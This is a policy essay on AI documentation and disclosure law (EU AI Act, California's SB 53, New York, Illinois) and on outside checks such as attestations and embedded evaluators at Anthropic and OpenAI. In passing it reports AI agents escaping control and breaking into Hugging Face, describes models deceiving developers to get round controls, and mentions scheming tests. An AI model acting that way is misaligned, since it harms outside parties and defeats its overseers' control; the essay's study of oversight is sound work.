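For decades, lawmakers have required disclosures about loans, medical treatment, privacy and other matters. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that this approach has failed because people mostly ignore the disclosures, misunderstand them or cannot use them to make better decisions. Each new notice also competes with the others for readers' attention. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

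The evidence for some well-known success stories is also weaker than it first seemed. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in the late 1990s, and Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that this had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader showed that the finding no longer held with better data and methods. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway.

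AI documentation shows signs of similar problems. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed ways to document AI and 22 studies with evidence about their use. It concludes that there is limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance, although Winecoff and Bogen both work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has campaigned for fuller documentation. Only eight of the 37 proposals included evidence from being used in practice.

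The reviewed studies describe staff who glance at a document and then ask for a meeting. The writers were often short of time, and some left questions blank or reused text about a different system. Organisations seldom made documentation a priority unless a regulation or a client required it, and employees felt it counted for less in promotions than work on the product. If a law requires a document, staff may therefore produce one without thinking about its content.

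Defenders of disclosure can reply that a document can help many people even if few read it. If one procurement officer reads the firm's test report carefully and refuses to buy, every patient in the group benefits, including those who never look at a notice. Experts also read for others. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gave everyone else a reason to doubt part of the company's argument, and Reed and colleagues made Google's test scores more informative by adding human experts' results. Neither could have done this if the companies had published nothing. This reply works best for detailed documents, which are the ones ordinary readers find hardest to use.

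Another reply is that writing a document changes what the writers do. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, and that describing how a test covers the intended uses can reveal cases the test has missed. This is plausible, but they offer no data. The research that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed is mixed. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised the same concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. The results were more encouraging in a study of Wikipedia communities, where people who documented a model together and discussed its trade-offs made better-informed decisions about its design and use.

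If writing does help, it has to happen early enough to affect the work. If the firm had drafted its limitations entry before collecting test messages, someone might have noticed that none would come from children's clinics and asked for some. The firm wrote the entry after the test, when it could only warn the hospital about the gap.

The sceptics' evidence is strongest against the patients' notice. Few patients will read it, and those who most need the advice may be the least able to understand it. The hospital group should therefore not count the notice as a safeguard in its residual-risk statement. The eight-hour rule protects people even if they haven't read anything, as long as the nurses follow it.

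The notice is still useful to patients who read it, and the group could check whether they understand it with a small test, showing the draft to 20 patients and asking each what they would do about chest pain at nine in the evening. If several would still send a message, the notice needs rewriting. Even if all 20 answered correctly, as many as 14% or so of similar patients could still get it wrong (the 95% upper bound).

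## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

The hospital group can choose how to word its notice to patients, but the law may require it to give one, depending on the country and the date. Most of the European rules that would cover the assistant do not yet apply in December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover only the developers of very large models, so they could affect the original model's developer, but not the software firm or the hospital.

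### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the act's list, which includes emergency patient triage, or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The assistant could qualify on either ground, though the firm might argue that sorting portal messages is not emergency triage.

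If the assistant is high-risk, the firm must give different information to different readers. Before selling the product, it must prepare technical documentation that authorities can demand to see but the public cannot. This documentation covers the design, the training data, the handling of risks and the test methods, and includes dated test reports signed by the people responsible. The firm must keep it for ten years.

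The hospital group receives instructions for use, which must state how accurate the assistant is, which known circumstances could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The firm would probably have to disclose the weak result for patients over 75, which it could omit under NIST's voluntary template.

If the assistant is on the act's list of uses, the hospital group must also tell patients that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Someone whose health suffers because of such a decision has the right to ask for an explanation of the part the system played.

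After the sale, the firm must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the assistant performs, which the act calls post-market monitoring. It must also report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident, so the case of the stroke patient with permanent weakness would qualify. If the assistant is a medical device, however, most such reports go through the separate rules for devices.

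### Which European dates moved

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original timetable is in *Article 113, EU AI Act* and a few other articles.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses on the act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
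| The European Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |
| Documentation of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Documentation of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries that had not yet set up their authorities. It also provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small and medium-sized firms.

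The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a chapter that started to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the monitoring and reporting articles seem to cover no systems.

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Version 2.1 of the assistant, in use since October 2026, would therefore be exempt in a private hospital, though a later version built on a newer release of the original model might not be. This gives the firm a reason to keep selling the old version, even if the new one catches more urgent messages.

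### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The language model inside the assistant probably counts as a general-purpose model, and its developer has separate duties. The developer must prepare technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

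A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The exemption could explain why the firm got no reply when it asked for a list of training sources. The developer may not have to disclose anything to the firm beyond the public summary, which names the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text.

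The high-risk rules will give the firm another way to get information once they apply. They require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The July amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

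The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's properties, distribution and licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing and energy use. The form marks each item for one or more of three readers: the AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies. For example, downstream companies receive the type and origin of the training data, but only the authorities receive figures on computing and energy. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years and normally answer downstream companies' requests for more information within 14 days.

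The act's list of information for downstream companies does not include test results, even though the information is meant to explain what the model can and cannot do. So even with a complete form, the firm would still need to run its own tests on patients' messages.

The code's other main document, the safety and security model report, is only for models with systemic risk. The developer gives it to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it first supplies an interim version. The report describes the model, its intended behavior, the risks, the tests and the safeguards. It must justify the decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results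 for itself.

This is more than the frontier developers include in most of their public claims about risk, but the public may see little of it. Signatories publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The hospital's firm would be outside the law even if it had downloaded a model trained with that much computing, because the threshold applies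 to the computing that a developer has itself used or plans to use.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

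A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages these risks. The framework covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

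When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The basic report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

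Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Finally, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only an annual summary without names.

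The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would apparently face no fine under it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After late amendments, its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference in timing is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office in the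 Department of Financial Services that can make further rules.

According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's incident form must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. California's form has the same four items. Neither form requires the model's version, nor does the OECD format.

The attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report. New York Law Journal (2025) puts the penalty for a first violation at $1 million and calls the stakes "modest". Repeat violations can cost $3 million, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

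Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need to publish frameworks or undergo audits until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main difference from the other two laws is that it requires an annual audit by an outside party. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

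### US federal agencies and hospitals

The federal government has rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. By April 2026, agencies had to be testing such systems before use, writing impact assessments, monitoring performance, and giving affected people a human review or an appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

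M-25-21 would bind the hospital group only if it were part of the federal government, as veterans' hospitals are. Even then, much of the documentation could stay internal. The agency publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses and summaries of any waivers, and OMB can ask for more.

The FDA's medical device reporting regulation is much older and applies to private hospitals as well. A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, which publishes many of these reports in a searchable database.

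The assistant falls under this rule only if it is a device. The firm might argue that the assistant is administrative software, or that it merely supports a nurse's decision. The second argument looks weak, because the exemption for decision support applies only if the professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and the nurses see only a label. If the rule applies, the hospital group would have to notify the firm about the stroke patient, regardless of their contract.

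### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who discloses | What | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider (here, the firm) | Technical documentation and monitoring plan; instructions for use | Authorities on request; deployers | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
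| EU AI Act, people affected | The deployer (here, the hospital group) | That a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them | Patients | From 2 December 2027, for uses on the act's list | As above |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | The system's provider | Incident report | National authority | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Set by each country |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Documentation; training summary | Authorities on request and downstream companies; the public | From release, since 2 August 2025 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
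| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents; for signatories of the code, also a model report | AI Office | Without undue delay; model report by release | As above |
| SB 53, publication | Large frontier developers; smaller ones publish a basic report only | Framework and transparency report | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
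| SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | As above |
| SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in an emergency | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | As above |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | As in California | The public and the new state office | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
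| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Much as in California, plus annual audits | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement close to that of the other two states |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Inventory of AI uses; summaries of waivers | The public and OMB | Inventory every year | No fine, but the agency must stop using the system |
| FDA device reporting | Hospitals and manufacturers | Deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturer and FDA | 10 working days for hospitals, usually 30 days for manufacturers | Civil penalties for serious or knowing failures |

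### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of SB 53 a year after it passed, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected, so the law makes companies disclose what they know and gives the state some means of checking it.

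Risks that had been hypothetical were documented that year, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. But the fullest account of the best-known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from the companies and from investigators OpenAI had invited. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Their study is mainly a guide to carrying out such laws. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the study is at OpenAI.

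California did not consider the break-in reportable under SB 53, and the law's definition shows why. A critical safety incident can be one of four things:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

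OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries. The fourth item is the only one that could plausibly have applied. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, which is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. But someone would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU code of practice would suit such a case better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if no one is hurt.

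*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. The legislature might only need to add unauthorised access to other organisations' computers to SB 53's list of reportable incidents.

A reporting duty also does not guarantee a good investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are stronger because they require the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the incident's cause.

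The number of reports that California has received is not yet public. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing its annual summaries on 1 January 2027.

There has been little enforcement so far. California's November suit against OpenAI accuses the company, among other things, of withholding details of some incidents. It is too early for a ruling, and by early December there was no sign of any penalty under SB 53. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August.

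### Arguments for and against disclosure duties

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that wrote specific safeguards into law might soon have to rewrite them. Under a disclosure law, the developer updates its own framework, and the state can hold the developer to what it has published.

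That last point is a change for companies whose commitments used to be voluntary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which puts careful developers at less of a disadvantage. Customers may also benefit. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* advises companies to use developers' transparency reports and audit summaries when choosing suppliers.

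The most common objection is cost. In his order against state AI laws, President Trump argued that a patchwork of 50 regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. This objection is weak against the three frontier laws, since their main duties start at $500 million in revenue. But contracts may pass some costs on to smaller companies. Thompson Coburn expects developers to make customers report misuse and cooperate with investigations, so a firm like the hospital's could have to do work that no law requires of it.

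The objection is stronger in Europe, where a small firm with one high-risk product has to write full technical documentation. Strict rules may also keep products out of a market. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that companies have sometimes released new models late there, or not at all. Companies can delay for other reasons, so this does not show that documentation duties were the cause.

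State laws on frontier AI are largely consistent with one another, although American AI law as a whole is fragmented. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the frontier laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. A developer could meet both California's and New York's incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, except in emergencies, which it would have to treat separately. The bigger uncertainty is whether federal law will override the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate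 frontier AI. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and lets the state accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own.

The hardest objection to answer is that SB 53 allows vague disclosures. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, but sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer can comply by publishing a lenient threshold. A developer also faces a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. For example, "We test for dangerous abilities before release" is much harder to break than "we test every model for at least four weeks, with safeguards off".

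The required summaries have the same weakness. A developer could report that it assessed catastrophic risk and found it low, without giving the number of test questions, the elicitation methods or what result would have changed its conclusion. The ban on materially false or misleading statements would cover a lie, but probably not a summary with so little detail. New York's new office could address this through its power to make rules. If it required developers to report their tests in the detail that McCaslin and colleagues propose, readers in every state would benefit, because developers publish these reports online.

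## What may be withheld, and how can outsiders check the rest?

Even a developer that wants to be open has to leave some things out. The firm can't publish its 400 test messages, because patients wrote them, and a frontier developer shouldn't publish questions that would help someone make a pathogen. Disclosure laws usually let companies remove sensitive details like these. But a company can give the same reasons for hiding a bad result, and someone who reads only the published version will struggle to tell whether it has done so.

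### Misuse, security, trade secrets and personal data

Some details would help people misuse a model, most clearly the questions and answers in a test of weapons skills. The list of words that trigger the hospital's word rule is a milder case. Patients who knew the list could add "chest pain" to a request for a repeat prescription. The risk of misuse does not justify hiding how many questions a weapons test had, who graded them or how the model scored, or hiding from nurses that a word rule exists. The firm could describe the rule publicly, report how many missed messages it catches, and restrict the list to the few people who maintain it.

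Security is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose testers find a phrase that makes the assistant label any message "not urgent". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models, covers cases like this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Under the policy, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, an attacker could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Transluce warns the developer about such flaws before publishing them.

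It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Without this distinction, a firm could call any embarrassing result a security issue. The assistant misses many urgent messages from patients who play down their symptoms. No attacker is involved, and nurses can make up for the weakness only if they know about it.

For the dangerous phrase, the firm could use a marked redaction, which leaves a visible gap and explains it:

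> [Removed: one phrase that makes the assistant label any message "not urgent". Reason: security. We will publish the phrase once every customer has installed a fix, and no later than 1 March 2027. The hospital group's security team already has it. None of the results above depends on it.]

The date matters because security reasons expire, and a redaction without one tends to become permanent.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, since often only the company that wants to keep the secret knows what a competitor could learn from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of such secrets, and both are reasonable. An omission from Anthropic's August Risk Report, which put the speed-up from AI below twofold, is more doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate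 just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Knowing how unsure Anthropic was probably wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. The uncertainty mattered to readers because Anthropic's own threshold was a doubling. A developer that can't publish an exact figure can still publish a range and say how confident it is.

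Personal data is the hospital group's main reason for withholding. It should not publish patients' messages, but privacy does not justify refusing to show a patient the label on their own message or withholding every breakdown by age. Aggregates can help, but they can still expose individuals. Suppose the system missed 11 urgent messages in October: five from patients under 50, five from patients aged 50 to 75, and one from a patient over 75. If the group hid only the last figure, anyone could recover it by subtracting the other two from 11. It could instead merge the older groups and publish "five under 50, six aged 50 or over". That protects the patient but also hides the age group the hospital is most worried about, so an auditor should see the full table.

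### Attestations

McCaslin and colleagues propose that when a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then signs a statement, called an attestation, confirming that it has seen the undisclosed evidence and explaining what that evidence supports. The developer includes the attestation in the report. STREAM marks the criteria where attestations are most likely to be needed, but developers may use one wherever they reasonably believe that publishing a detail would harm the public.

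The wording determines how much a reader learns. "Independent experts reviewed our tests and found them robust" is nearly worthless, because it doesn't say what the experts saw. An attestation of the firm's test could read:

> On 20 November, we read all 400 test messages and both nurses' labels at the firm's office. We counted 32 of 40 urgent messages labelled correctly, which matches the firm's report. The firm did not show us its training data, so we could not check whether any test messages were in it. The firm paid us a fixed fee and could not change this statement.

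In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR listed three forms of non-public evidence it had received (existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees) and tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on them.

Readers still have to trust the attester, who may have seen only what the developer chose to show. But an outside reviewer with access can catch mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because evidence from outside the report supported that conclusion.

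### Five ways to check a company's claims

Replication requires the least trust, because someone else repeats the test and compares the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning. The manipulation was discovered after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The hospital group could rerun the firm's 400 messages in an afternoon. Replication is often impossible with frontier models, because the developer may have tested a private version of the model or used questions that nobody else has.

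Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers who test public models on their own initiative lack legal protection, and that many never report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected companies. They propose a standard flaw report, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and a centre that would pass each report to every company concerned.

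In an audit with defined access, the developer provides agreed materials for an agreed time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and could see the model's reasoning. It relied more on what Anthropic supplied than on its own tests. Anthropic's material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

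An audit can have much narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. Even so, a veto weakens every review published under it, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked others.

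Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they may know classified facts about weapons that no company could put into a test. In December 2024, the British and US institutes published results from joint tests of OpenAI's o1, which depended on voluntary agreements. An agency may also have its own reasons to keep its most important findings secret.

Employees often know about a problem first. One OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible did. An employee can also report something that no outsider would think to ask about. But these reports depend on someone being willing to risk their career, and one person may know only some of the facts. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it protects only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

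Assessors who work inside a company can combine documents, tests and conversations with staff. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an outsider with only the model can't examine, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model.

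*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting embedded assessors now. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these commitments is legally binding. Illinois will require annual audits by law, but these involve much less than having a team of evaluators based at the company.

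On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team such access, and compared the team to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous, since METR is there by agreement, while bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

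Under the October terms, METR can include information unless Anthropic removes it. This reverses the default in some of METR's earlier work, such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which AI companies approved the non-public information that METR could include.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The description of the terms here draws mainly on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

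| Agreement | Access | What the company can remove | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people on site, with internal tools | Sensitive non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depended on anything removed |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and pre-approved employees | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
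| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | Findings about misaligned behaviour in that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety-case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
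| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, using Goodfire's own platform | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's first report under the new arrangement with Anthropic came out on 5 November, a week after its staff finished work there.

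Apollo Research's terms use "attestation" in a different sense from STREAM, to mean formal confirmation by OpenAI, the company under examination. Apollo Research can publish useful information from an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

To guard against excessive redaction, Transluce has negotiated for the unredacted report to go to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI's parent foundation, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. The committee can therefore see whether OpenAI's staff have cut too much, but the public would learn of it only if the committee or Transluce made it public.

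### Do these checks make company reports credible?

Anthropic says it aims to let outsiders examine evidence it can't publish, so that the public can rely on their conclusions. Whether this works depends on who pays the assessors, who decides what they look at, and who can cut or delay what they write.

Money is the least troubling of these, at least for the nonprofits. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access and tokens (the units in which they charge for a model's use). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research generally asks for market rates, arguing that evaluators in mature industries are paid that way. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

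Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but it is still unusual for an independent assessor to evaluate a possible buyer.

An unpaid assessor can also depend on the company, because it needs the company's permission to do the work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while the terms of the second are still open. This gives it an incentive to soften its findings, though nothing suggests that it will. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

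The scope of OpenAI's agreements is a bigger problem. METR can set its own priorities within a training run, but its agreement covers only one run. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This might well deter an employee with a complaint about management.

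OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair points about a voluntary pilot. But by 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo Research's account that OpenAI had narrowed the work. The limits may prevent Apollo Research from determining whether the models can act against users. If the final report finds no evidence of subversion, readers will need to check how much Apollo Research could examine before taking comfort from it.

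The best evidence on redaction so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

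Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, because competitors would want a detailed account of how a company made its research faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

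Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but can't check how it reached them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic probably did not welcome the second conclusion. That METR could publish it anyway shows independence and makes its agreement about the low risk more credible. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

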